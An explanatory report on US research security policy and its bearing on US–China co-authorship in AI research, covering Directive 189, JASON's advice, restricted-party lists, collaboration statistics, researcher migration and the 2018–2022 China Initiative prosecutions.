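# Research security policy and US–China co-authorship in AI research

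## What research security means and which research it covers

In the United States, research security means measures to stop foreign governments from misusing or covertly steering publicly funded research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), the heads of federal agencies mostly spoke of threats to "research integrity" before 2021, and Congress has passed several research security provisions without defining the term. The definition in use comes from White House guidance on a January 2021 presidential memorandum. It covers misappropriation of research that harms national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments.

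American officials usually have China's government in mind. AI is an awkward field for them because researchers at American and Chinese institutions still write AI papers together. Since 2018, federal policy has moved from prosecuting researchers who hid Chinese ties, to requiring applicants for federal money to disclose foreign ties, to forbidding some partnerships. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that in July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) was moving from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees. Such rules put US–China co-authored papers at risk, meaning papers with at least one author at a US institution and at least one at a Chinese institution, whatever their nationality.

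### Who pays for AI research, and whom a funder's rules bind

Funders, meaning federal agencies that pay for research through grants or contracts, support most of the computer science research at American universities. Universities spent $3.96 billion on research in computer and information sciences in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The federal government supplied $2.60 billion of that, or about 66%, compared with 55% across all fields. Universities contributed $0.86 billion of their own money, and businesses contributed $0.19 billion.

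The center's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* lists $1.15 billion from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War) and $0.91 billion from the NSF, together about 79% of the federal part. These figures are a rough guide to AI, since AI is only part of computer science and some AI work is done in other university departments. Still, a rule that both agencies adopt will cover most federally funded academic work in the field.

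Industry, however, now accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI also estimates that US public spending on AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, while private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Investment isn't the same as research spending, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

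A funder's rules work as conditions of an agreement. The university and its researchers accept the terms when they take an award, and they certify that they meet them. If a researcher knowingly leaves a source of support out of an application, the agency can reject it, end the award, or cut the researcher off from later funding. A company that pays for its own research has signed no such agreement, and its staff can write papers with colleagues in Beijing without asking any grant officer. (Export controls and sanctions are another kind of rule: they are laws, and they apply whoever paid for the research.)

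A university can face heavy pressure because one partnership may put hundreds of awards at risk. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that by October 2026 the Pentagon had told 30 universities to examine their links with institutions abroad or risk losing federal money, and that institutions were cutting ties to comply. The same threat has little effect on an AI company with no federal grants.

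### Openness as the default: Directive 189

American officials start from a policy that is forty years old. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American technology to build up its military, and some wanted controls on scientific papers and meetings. The Department of Defense and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded in 1982 that a great deal of technology had leaked, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The panel wanted total openness for the great majority of university research, secrecy for some of it, and limited restrictions short of secrecy for a small "gray area" in between.

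President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, on 21 September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results the owner ordinarily withholds for business or security reasons.

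Before making an award, a funder decides whether national security requires it to classify the work (make it officially secret). If so, the ordinary rules for secrets apply. If not, the funder may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Funders also periodically review their awards for work that has come to need classification. Apart from restrictions Congress enacts, this procedure leaves no room for Corson's gray area.

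Two details of the directive's wording matter for AI. First, it defines fundamental research by what happens to the results, whatever the subject, so work on the same training method is fundamental research in a university group that will publish it and proprietary research in a company that won't. The directive also covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't cover research that a company funds and publishes itself. Second, it makes an exception for statutes, so Congress can restrict unclassified research by law without breaching it. Congress has since done so in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and in the annual acts that authorise defence spending.

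By 2019 concern had shifted from the Soviet Union to China, and the NSF asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether some areas of fundamental research now needed more control. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) concluded that they did not. It called the directive a cornerstone that was still valid and urged the NSF to support reaffirming it. JASON argued mainly that nobody can in practice draw a boundary around a broad field and control what falls inside. Its first example was AI, because AI was already used throughout biology, chemistry, materials science and the social sciences. Even if someone could draw the boundary, JASON argued, restricting who may work inside it would shrink the pool of talent that the field needs. The group preferred to control narrow areas strictly, through classification, and opposed any new intermediate category of "controlled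 unclassified" research.

JASON recommended disclosure instead of restrictions. It said researchers should tell their universities and funders about every affiliation, commitment and source of support, and that failing to do so should be treated as a breach of research integrity as serious as falsifying data. The NSF accepted the recommendations in March 2020, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

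About four years later, in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), JASON still judged the principles of Directive 189 valid, but it now thought that the NSF should look for sensitive projects, meaning those where releasing information could have a significant, direct and predictable effect on national security. It favoured judging each project individually, because two projects in the same sub-field can carry very different risks. It also warned that China's steering of fundamental research toward military needs, and its limits on information leaving the country, might severely reduce what Americans gain from working with Chinese institutions.

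### Four risks, and how co-authorship differs from each

Officials and advisers have described many research security threats, most of which involve theft, undisclosed conflicts of interest, military use or covert steering of research. In 2019 JASON found enough verified instances of foreign misconduct to justify action, but it called the scale of the problem "poorly defined" and could not estimate how often misconduct occurred. Co-authorship often comes up in the same discussions and is easily confused with these threats.

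JASON defined theft as taking intellectual property, including samples, software and ideas, without the permission of the lead researcher or the host institution. Under this definition, a peer reviewer who passes on a confidential grant proposal commits theft. A co-author, by contrast, has the team's permission to work on results that they all intend to publish. JASON also noted that some conduct that intelligence and law enforcement officials had interpreted as theft looked like ordinary collegial sharing, for instance between a professor and a former postdoctoral researcher who was setting up a group abroad. A co-author, who sees the drafts and data early, can still steal by taking what the team had not agreed to share, but this would be theft whether or not they were named on the paper.

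Conflicts of interest do harm largely because they are concealed. JASON gives the example of a professor who runs a federally funded laboratory at home and, without telling the home university, a second laboratory abroad that does related work with foreign money. Once the professor discloses the second laboratory, the university can check that the projects don't overlap. A joint paper normally lists each author's affiliation, so it is a poor way to hide a relationship. It can even expose one. JASON cited a study that searched co-authorship records for undisclosed military connections and found 188 scholars in the United States affiliated with foreign military institutions. Most joint papers, though, probably don't point to a hidden tie.

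Co-authorship bears most directly on the risk of military use. A Chinese military laboratory can read a published AI paper whether or not any of its authors works in China. But collaborators also share knowledge that the paper leaves out, such as which attempts failed and how to get a method to run. How much this matters depends on the project and the partner. It matters more with a university that builds weapons than with a teaching hospital.

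In covert steering, a foreign government uses hidden rewards or pressure to shape what a researcher does. JASON examined recruitment contracts that required the researcher to keep the contract secret, which allowed the recruiter to threaten the researcher with exposure. A government can also withhold a student's scholarship until the student reports on the laboratory's work. Chinese law adds to the concern because it requires citizens and organisations to help the security services when asked. Co-authors also influence one another's research, but they do so openly and can refuse one another's suggestions. JASON added that scholars from China are typically not acting for the Chinese government, and that universities and officials should judge them by their own conduct.

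### The lists

Officials increasingly rely on restricted-party lists to decide which partners are risky. These are US government lists of organisations or people with whom the law or a funder limits some dealings. Four of them are relevant to research with China.

- The Entity List, which the Commerce Department keeps, names organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods and technology without a licence.
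- The 1260H list, which the Pentagon publishes every year, names companies that it considers Chinese military companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States.
- The 1286 list, also the Pentagon's, names foreign academic and research institutions that it ties to problematic activity, such as working under the direction of a country's military or intelligence agencies.
- The Specially Designated Nationals list, which the Treasury keeps for sanctions, names people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may generally do no business.

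The two numbers are section numbers from defence authorisation acts, according to the Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*. The government drew up the four lists for different purposes, and an institution can be on one but not the others. Funders have recently begun to use such lists to rule out research partners.

### A different job: limiting a kind of research

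All four lists contain names, not research topics. That matters for self-improvement research, which is work on AI systems that produce their own training tasks or data, change their own code or training, or train successors with little human input. Suppose a team has a language model write programming puzzles, attempt them, and run each attempt to see whether it works. The team then trains the model on the attempts that worked and repeats the process with the improved model. After the first round, no person needs to write a puzzle or mark an answer. The worry is that a system might become more capable faster than people can check it.

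Research security rules were built to protect funded research from a rival. They might also limit this kind of research, at least where it crosses the US–China border, but that is not their purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*, updated in November 2026, describes the current framework as based largely on the risks of "certain relationships and behaviors". If an American replaces the Chinese co-author on the puzzle project above, the research security problem may disappear even though the research is the same.

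The two jobs also have opposite measures of success. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, aims to protect American research from theft, diversion and exploitation without slowing it down. It claims that American research remains open, but it also plans to prohibit fundamental research funding to high-risk entities. An official with that aim would want the puzzle project to go ahead quickly with trusted partners, while someone who wants to limit self-improvement research would want it to slow down or stop, whoever the partners are. They would also disagree about publication. Under Directive 189, unclassified results should normally be available to everyone, but someone who thinks the method itself is dangerous would not want it shared.

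Some American policy does control research by its content. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the life sciences, where oversight of laboratory work, including fundamental research, depends on the type of experiment and the biological agent. A limit on self-improvement research would need a similar test that identifies the puzzle project by what the model does. The limit would also have to cover companies that have never applied for a grant.

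## How many AI papers have both American and Chinese authors

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted more than 46,000 such papers over about ten years, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The UK and Australia came a distant second and third among China's partners. China is also the strongest AI research partner of the UK and the European Union, based on data for 2000 to 2024 reported in Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025).

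Most AI papers from either country have no author in the other. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, which uses the Web of Science citation database, reports that 14% of American AI papers from 1991 to 2019 had a co-author in China. That is a large share for one partner country (the UK's was 4% and Canada's 3%), but a ban on Chinese co-authors would not affect the other 86%. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) reports that less than 12% of China's AI papers had American co-authors. More than 70% had no foreign co-author.

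The total number of joint papers depends heavily on what counts as an AI paper. The Web of Science search behind the 14% figure found about 464,000 AI articles published since 1991. Two studies discussed below used 2 million and 5.4 million papers from other databases, covering similar periods. Comparing years within one database is reasonable, but figures from different databases may not describe the same literature. All of these studies sort papers by broad field, so none gives a figure for self-improvement research.

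### More joint papers, but fewer than expected

Fewer than 1,000 AI papers a year had both American and Chinese authors before 2010, and the number climbed over the following decade, according to *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023). Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that the number roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest annual rise since 2010.

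Over the same years China's output of AI research grew enormously, so some rise in joint papers was to be expected even if nobody became keener to work across the Pacific. A simple way to allow for this is to ask how many joint papers there would be if authors found each other at random:

expected joint papers = (US papers × Chinese papers) ÷ all papers

Under random mixing, the share of American AI papers with a Chinese co-author should equal China's share of all AI papers. AlShebli and colleagues attributed about 18% of the world's AI papers from 2000 to 2021 to China and about 25% to the United States. So about 18% of American papers should have had a Chinese co-author. The Web of Science figure is 14%, roughly four fifths of the expected share. Similarly, about 25% of China's papers should have had an American co-author, but the figure above is less than 12%, under half the expected share.

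Within one database, the two calculations would have to give the same answer. They differ here because the databases differ on which country publishes more and cover somewhat different years. Both results are still below what chance would give, and the true gap is probably wider. AlShebli and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its last author (by convention the head of the laboratory), so a country's total leaves out papers for which it supplied only other authors. Their database also lacks papers written in Chinese. Correcting for either omission would raise the expected number of joint papers.

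Random mixing is a crude standard, however, because researchers everywhere mostly work with people nearby. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers all of science, reports that collaboration has stayed mostly domestic in the six most active research countries, including the United States and China. If there are fewer US–China papers than random mixing would produce, it could mean that Americans and Chinese avoid each other, or only that both prefer colleagues at home.

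In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used 1.99 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to build a network for each year, linking two countries if their researchers wrote papers together. For each year they also generated 500 random networks that kept, on average, each country's number of partner countries and number of international papers, but shuffled which countries worked together. Purely domestic papers create no links, so a preference for colleagues at home can't produce a gap between the real and random networks.

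The random networks give an expected number of joint papers for every pair of countries, along with a standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies from one random network to the next. The researchers scored each pair with

z = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

If the random networks averaged 5,000 joint papers for a pair of countries, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the real number was 3,500, the score would be −1.5. This method is useful because raw counts can make large countries' ties look stronger than they are. In 2021 Italy had 198 joint AI papers with France, and Tunisia had 52. But those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while France accounted for about 5% of Italy's.

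Between 2000 and 2021 the number of US–China papers rose steadily, and from 2008 the two countries had more joint papers than any other pair. The expected number was even higher and rose faster, so the score fell further below zero. Citations between the two countries showed the same pattern. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways of randomising the networks and found the same divergence.

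They conclude that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration. That may be right, but rivalry is only one possible reason. The largest producers of AI research are mostly diverging from one another, and so are the largest producers inside Europe, including France and Germany, which have no research security dispute. Countries may have less need to collaborate with each other as their research systems grow. Size doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since the UK and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers, moved closer to the United States over the same years while moving away from China.

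The gap was already widening in the 2000s, long before the Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018. American policy therefore didn't create the gap, though it may have widened it later.

### Whether the number has started to fall

The study with the most recent data suggests a turn after 2021, just where Gallo and colleagues' data stop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped international collaboration in 1.4 million AI publications from the Web of Science, covering 2000 to 2025, and divided the period into four phases:

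- 2000–2009: a network led by Western countries, with a single centre.
- 2010–2016: China's rise and the emergence of a second centre.
- 2017–2021: peak collaboration, under growing political strain.
- 2022–2025: "strategic bifurcation", as the network splits.

They found that China now leads in publication volume, while the United States keeps more structural influence, meaning influence that comes from its position in the network. They also argue that political intervention increasingly shapes who works with whom. A network can split in this sense even as the number of joint papers grows, if links within each side grow faster than links between the sides. The phases are therefore good evidence that the two research communities are drifting apart, but weaker evidence about the number of joint papers.

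The often-cited fall of about 20% in US–China papers since 2017 covers all of science, not just AI. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published in November 2025, reports that joint papers fell 18%, from a peak of about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, based on National Science Foundation data. Data from the analytics company Clarivate show a similar decline between 2017 and 2024. American scientists didn't retreat from foreign partners in general, since over that longer period their papers with the European Union grew by 21%, those with Japan held steady and those with India nearly doubled.

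AI makes up roughly a tenth of that total. Georgetown counted 46,000 US–China AI papers over a decade, or about 4,600 a year, though the comparison is inexact because the two counts use different databases. Joint AI papers could have kept growing while the total shrank.

The Quincy Institute says that co-authorship in AI has sharply declined. Joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54% over ten years, and those on topic modelling, a way of sorting documents by theme, fell by 51%. Papers on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 78%. This contrast is consistent with national security concerns having an effect, but topic labels go out of date quickly in AI. Two researchers who used to write about image recognition may now write about language models, in which case their joint papers have changed topic without becoming fewer. A halving across the whole field would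 also be hard to reconcile with the fourfold rise up to 2021.

Conference papers should be a better guide, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that the share of machine learning papers with international teams had recently declined, and they linked the decline to tension between the United States and China. But their support for that explanation is thin, because they rely on the 2.1% growth that Stanford reported for 2021, which was slow but still an increase.

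The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors can fall because Chinese researchers publish more papers among themselves. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) attributes much of the recent decline to this growth. It finds that the share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 subject categories it examines. The decline was smallest in engineering, at 2.7 percentage points, and largest in psychology, at 17.3 points. If American restrictions were the main cause, one would expect roughly the reverse. Growth in domestic papers can't explain the drop from 55,000 joint papers to 45,000, because it doesn't reduce the number of joint ones. But because of that growth, a falling percentage without a count is weak evidence that people have stopped working together.

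China's growth is also still raising the number of joint papers that chance predicts, so the actual number would have to rise every year just to keep up. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, reports accepting 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. By then China had become the largest contributor of accepted papers and was growing faster than anywhere else, as Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found.

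On this evidence, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors rose until at least 2021, but it fell increasingly short of what the two countries' size would predict. It is still unclear whether the number has dropped since then.

### The people behind the joint papers

Much of this collaboration depends on people who have lived in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues identified 362,929 AI scientists and traced those whose published affiliations changed from one country to the other. Most of the scientists who moved to China came from the United States, and China was the largest source of those who moved to the United States. Based on their names, at least 96% of the movers in each direction had Asian ancestry.

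The researchers compared AI scientists who had moved between the United States and China with scientists in their new country who had similar career lengths, publication records and citation counts. In China, 54% of those who had come from the United States went on to write with US-based colleagues, against 3% of the comparison group. In the United States, 42% of those who had come from China wrote with colleagues in China, against 1.5% of the comparison group.

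These ties last a long time. Scientists who moved to China worked with Americans at a rate of 57% just after the move and about 36% a decade later. For those who moved to the United States, the rate rose slightly, from 45% to 51%. A typical joint paper may well begin with a former student and an old supervisor, or with two people who once shared an office. If so, rules that discourage people from moving would reduce co-authorship some years later, even if the rules didn't cover co-authorship.

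### Whether joint papers have more impact

Supporters of collaboration often say that joint papers are better. AlShebli and colleagues tested the narrower claim that these papers are cited more. They counted each paper's citations in its first two years, then compared papers with both American and Chinese authors to papers with authors from only one of the two countries.

A plain comparison would be unfair because joint papers have larger teams on average, and the Chinese-led ones more often come from a top-100 institution. Both differences could raise citation counts whoever the partner is. The researchers therefore used coarsened exact matching to group papers by year of publication, team size and the last author's affiliation, and compared papers only within each group.

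Chinese-led papers with an American co-author were cited more than comparable papers without one throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but was associated with significantly more citations in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of the seven other areas of computer science the researchers checked, such as databases and computer security.

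Selection might explain the advantage, since strong researchers may be more likely to find partners abroad and their papers might have done well anyway. Matching on institution only partly addresses this, because a famous university employs both leading and ordinary researchers. The researchers therefore also compared papers by the same last author, with and without co-authors from the other country. The advantage remained, so better laboratory heads are unlikely to account for all of it.

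Comparing papers with the same last author doesn't control for differences among the other authors, and the study's migration data suggest that those differences matter. Scientists in China who had moved from the United States were more experienced, more productive and more cited than those who hadn't, and the same was true of scientists in the United States who had moved from China. Both groups were also far more likely to write joint papers. An American professor's Chinese co-author is therefore quite likely to be an unusually good researcher, who might have been a valuable partner in any country. The professor may also save the most promising ideas for the strongest partners. Matching on published records can't correct for this, because the records don't contain the quality of an idea before the paper comes out.

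Another possibility is that joint papers have two home audiences. AlShebli and colleagues tried to rule out favouritism by dropping citations from American papers to American-led work and from Chinese papers to Chinese-led work, and the pattern remained. But if an American-led paper has a co-author in Beijing, this method still counts all its Chinese citations, which the co-author would be expected to attract.

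Conference results partly answer this objection. The researchers found that joint papers were overrepresented among those accepted at five top AI conferences where reviewers don't see the authors' names. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote a paper can't favour a compatriot, so the joint papers were probably somewhat better on average by the standards of the field. It is still unclear whether collaboration improved them or researchers chose strong partners and promising projects for joint work.

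The study also found that American-led papers gained most from collaboration with China, whereas Chinese-led papers gained more from collaboration with India, South Korea, Australia, the UK or Canada than with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may therefore lose more if the two countries stop working together. They call this exploratory, and selection could easily distort the ranking, since scientists who find a partner in India may differ from those who find one in America. The data also end in 2021, before large language models took over much of the field. These limits leave it plausible but unproven that collaboration itself improves papers, though there is much firmer evidence that the two countries' stronger researchers take part in it.

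### What a count of affiliations misses

Every figure so far depends on the addresses authors give. An address shows where someone works, but some people and companies can't be clearly assigned to one country.

The largest omission is Chinese researchers who work in the United States. If two graduates of Tsinghua University write a paper at Google in California, the paper counts as purely American. In a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019, 27% of those working at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 31% in the United States.

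*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, revisited that sample. Exactly 100 of the researchers had studied in China as undergraduates and were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to companies or universities in China, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Surprisingly few had left, despite years of political tension, visa trouble and pandemic travel bans.

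The few who left may be disproportionately important. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Research from the Hoover Institution looked at the 356 researchers who wrote seven papers for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and found that most of those who had trained in the United States went back to China. This is compatible with the Carnegie study's result, because that study began with people already established in America, while a list of DeepSeek's authors is bound to include many people who chose to work in China.

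The United States has more reason to worry about fewer researchers arriving than about researchers leaving. At NeurIPS in 2022, nearly half of the sampled authors had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29% three years earlier. But the share working at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, and the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang cautiously interpret this as a sign that more talented Chinese researchers now stay at home from the start. In *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), The New York Times reports that Chinese researchers already in the United States said visas had become hard to get and that they were wary of travelling abroad in case officials refused to let them back in. Researchers who move between the two countries write so many of the joint papers that fewer arrivals now would probably mean fewer joint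 papers in the 2030s.

Company laboratories are also hard to classify, because a laboratory and its owner can be in different countries. Microsoft Research Asia is an American company's laboratory in China, which Bill Gates set up in 1998, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) recounts. A paper that its staff write with Microsoft colleagues near Seattle counts as a US–China paper by location, although every author has the same employer. If a Chinese company's staff in California write a paper with a Stanford professor, it counts as entirely American by location. Some employers have offices in both countries. KrASIA reported that one company recruiting at NeurIPS in 2025 had offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing.

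Authors with two affiliations create a similar problem. A professor who lists a university in Beijing and a company in California could make a paper count as a US–China collaboration even without a co-author. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined all the papers accepted at NeurIPS that year and noted a growing number of authors with double affiliations. Anyone counting joint papers has to decide whether to count such an author under one country or both. AlShebli and colleagues counted these scientists once in each country when measuring the workforce, but left them out when tracing who had moved.

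Finally, researchers can build on each other's work without meeting. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how many American startups now develop products on top of Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and other downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap and perform well. University laboratories can download these models too. A student in Michigan can use a model trained in Hangzhou to generate practice problems for training a new model, then publish the results in a paper with only American authors.

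## The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

On 1 November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and other threats that officials linked to China's government. It directed federal prosecutors and the FBI to put more effort into certain kinds of case under existing laws.

The Department of Justice listed ten goals for the China Initiative in a fact sheet. The first was to identify the most important trade secret cases and give investigators enough resources to finish them. The second was to develop a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in laboratories and universities who were "being coopted into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests". Other goals concerned foreign investment, telecommunications equipment, bribery by Chinese companies and unregistered political agents.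 John Demers, who headed the department's National Security Division, led the programme with a senior FBI official and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts.

The second goal was hard to turn into criminal cases. A professor who explains a method to a colleague in Wuhan usually breaks no law if the work is unclassified and intended for publication. Prosecutors could more easily show that the professor had left a Chinese job off a grant application, or Chinese income off a tax return. Many of the academic cases relied on omissions like these.

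### From trade secrets to grant applications

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so the best count comes from journalists. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao built a database that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. They began with the press releases on the department's China Initiative web page and looked up each defendant in PACER, the federal courts' online archive. The court documents did not always match the press releases, they explained in *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (The China Project, 2021). They also added cases that officials had acknowledged as part of the programme but left off the page. After they asked the department for comment, it removed 39 defendants from the page, including some whose prosecutions had failed.

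The database contained 77 cases and 148 individual defendants, of whom 130, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. The journalists classed 23 cases as "research integrity" cases, which mostly alleged that a researcher had hidden ties to China. None of these began in 2018, but they made up 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020.

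Only 40 defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, which is 27% of the 148. Critics often cite this figure, but it makes the programme look weaker in court than it was. Another 95 people still faced charges, and 71 of them were out of reach because the authorities didn't know where they were or couldn't extradite them. A fairer measure leaves out the pending cases:

convictions ÷ defendants whose cases had ended = 40 ÷ 53, or about 75%

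That conviction rate is still low for federal prosecutors, who normally win convictions against about nine in ten defendants. The rate covers hackers and smugglers as well as professors, so it is weak evidence of how often the academic cases succeeded.

### Four professors

Two legal tests decided most of the academic cases. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. To prove a criminal false statement, they must show that the person knew the statement was false and that it was material, meaning it could influence an agency's decision. A researcher can therefore break a university's rules by concealing a Chinese post without committing either crime.

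Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor to stand trial under the initiative. FBI agents arrested him in February 2020 after watching him for 21 months. Prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They argued that he had hidden a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology to get money from NASA, which by law may not fund joint work with Chinese universities.

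At trial an FBI agent admitted using false information during the investigation, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count. He found no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. He also noted that the university's guidance could have led Hu to believe the restriction didn't apply to him.

The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), never reached trial. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 with wire fraud for leaving Chinese affiliations out of an application to the Department of Energy, and with tax-related offences over a foreign bank account. They also publicly cited about $29 million in foreign funding. MIT replied that much of this money came from a Chinese university to fund a collaboration with MIT, not Chen personally.

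MIT paid for Chen's defence, and close to 200 people signed a letter supporting him within about a week of his arrest, according to The Wire China. A year later prosecutors dropped the case, conceding that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that the application didn't require Chen to list the affiliations, and that listing them would not have changed the funding decision. Chen later described the emotional toll on himself, his wife and his children in AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*.

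Prosecutors had much stronger evidence against Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. He had signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state recruitment programme. The contract promised him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. When Defense Department investigators asked about the programme in 2018, he denied taking part, and he led Harvard to give the National Institutes of Health (NIH) a similar false answer. He also failed to report income and a Chinese bank account on his tax filings, and told FBI agents that he had brought some of the money home in cash.

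In December 2021 a jury convicted Lieber on all six counts, two for false statements and four for tax and bank-reporting offences. Prosecutors had not accused him of passing secrets to China. In 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine, plus $33,600 in restitution to the tax authorities. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

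Prosecutors showed that Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, had negotiated a job at Fuzhou University without telling his employer, and had misled Kansas administrators about where he was while working in China. In April 2022 a jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, and acquitted him on four other counts.

The trial judge overturned the fraud convictions that September. She accepted that Tao had been deceptive but found no evidence that he had obtained money through the deception, because he had done the research that the agencies were funding. His conviction for making a false statement on a University of Kansas form stood until July 2024, when a federal appeals court reversed it by two votes to one. The majority held that when Tao filed the form, neither the Energy Department nor the NSF was considering a funding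 decision that his answer could have influenced.

Lieber is the only one of the four whose conviction stands and the only one not of Chinese descent. That doesn't settle whether prosecutors were biased, because he also told federal officials the clearest lies. In the other three cases, prosecutors treated incomplete or misleading disclosure as fraud, but it did not meet the legal tests. Some academic cases did succeed, including that of Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatology researcher at Ohio State University, who pleaded guilty to lying about Chinese ties on NIH grant applications and received 37 months in prison.

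### The AI researchers among the defendants

None of the four professors worked on AI. At least two other defendants did. Both were early-career researchers from China whom prosecutors accused of hiding links to the Chinese military when they applied for visas. The count might be higher if AI were defined broadly enough to include self-driving cars.

The Los Angeles Times article *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) describes the case of Guan Lei, a 30-year-old computer science student visiting the University of California, Los Angeles. FBI officials suspected he might be stealing industrial secrets but could not establish espionage. Prosecutors instead charged him with visa fraud, making false statements and destroying evidence. He spent more than eight months in jail awaiting trial. Prosecutors also charged Kaikai Zhao, a doctoral student in machine learning at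 Indiana University, with visa fraud in July 2020.

In July 2021 the government dropped both cases and those against three biomedical researchers (The Scientist, *US Moves to Drop Visa Fraud Charges Against Chinese Researchers*). Prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges against Zhao with prejudice, which means they cannot bring them again (APA Justice, *Kaikai Zhao*).

Two of the 77 cases involved AI, a small share for a field that American officials regard as strategically vital. Guan and Zhao faced charges over their visa applications. Neither case depended on what they had published or on co-authorship, the main kind of AI collaboration.

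### Why the programme ended

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in November 2021 and ordered a review that lasted three months. On 23 February 2022 he announced the end of the China Initiative. He gave two kinds of reasons in the speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022).

The first was its effect on people of Chinese descent. According to The Washington Times (2022), Olsen said that by grouping many different cases under one label, the department had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Olsen had been a civil rights lawyer, and Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Ends Trump-Era China Initiative* (2022) notes his concern that opposition to the initiative could undermine confidence in the department. He said he believed that genuine concern for national security had driven the prosecutors.

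His other reason was that China was not the only threat. The department replaced the initiative with a Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ drops Trump-era 'China Initiative' but remains focused on nation-state threats*.

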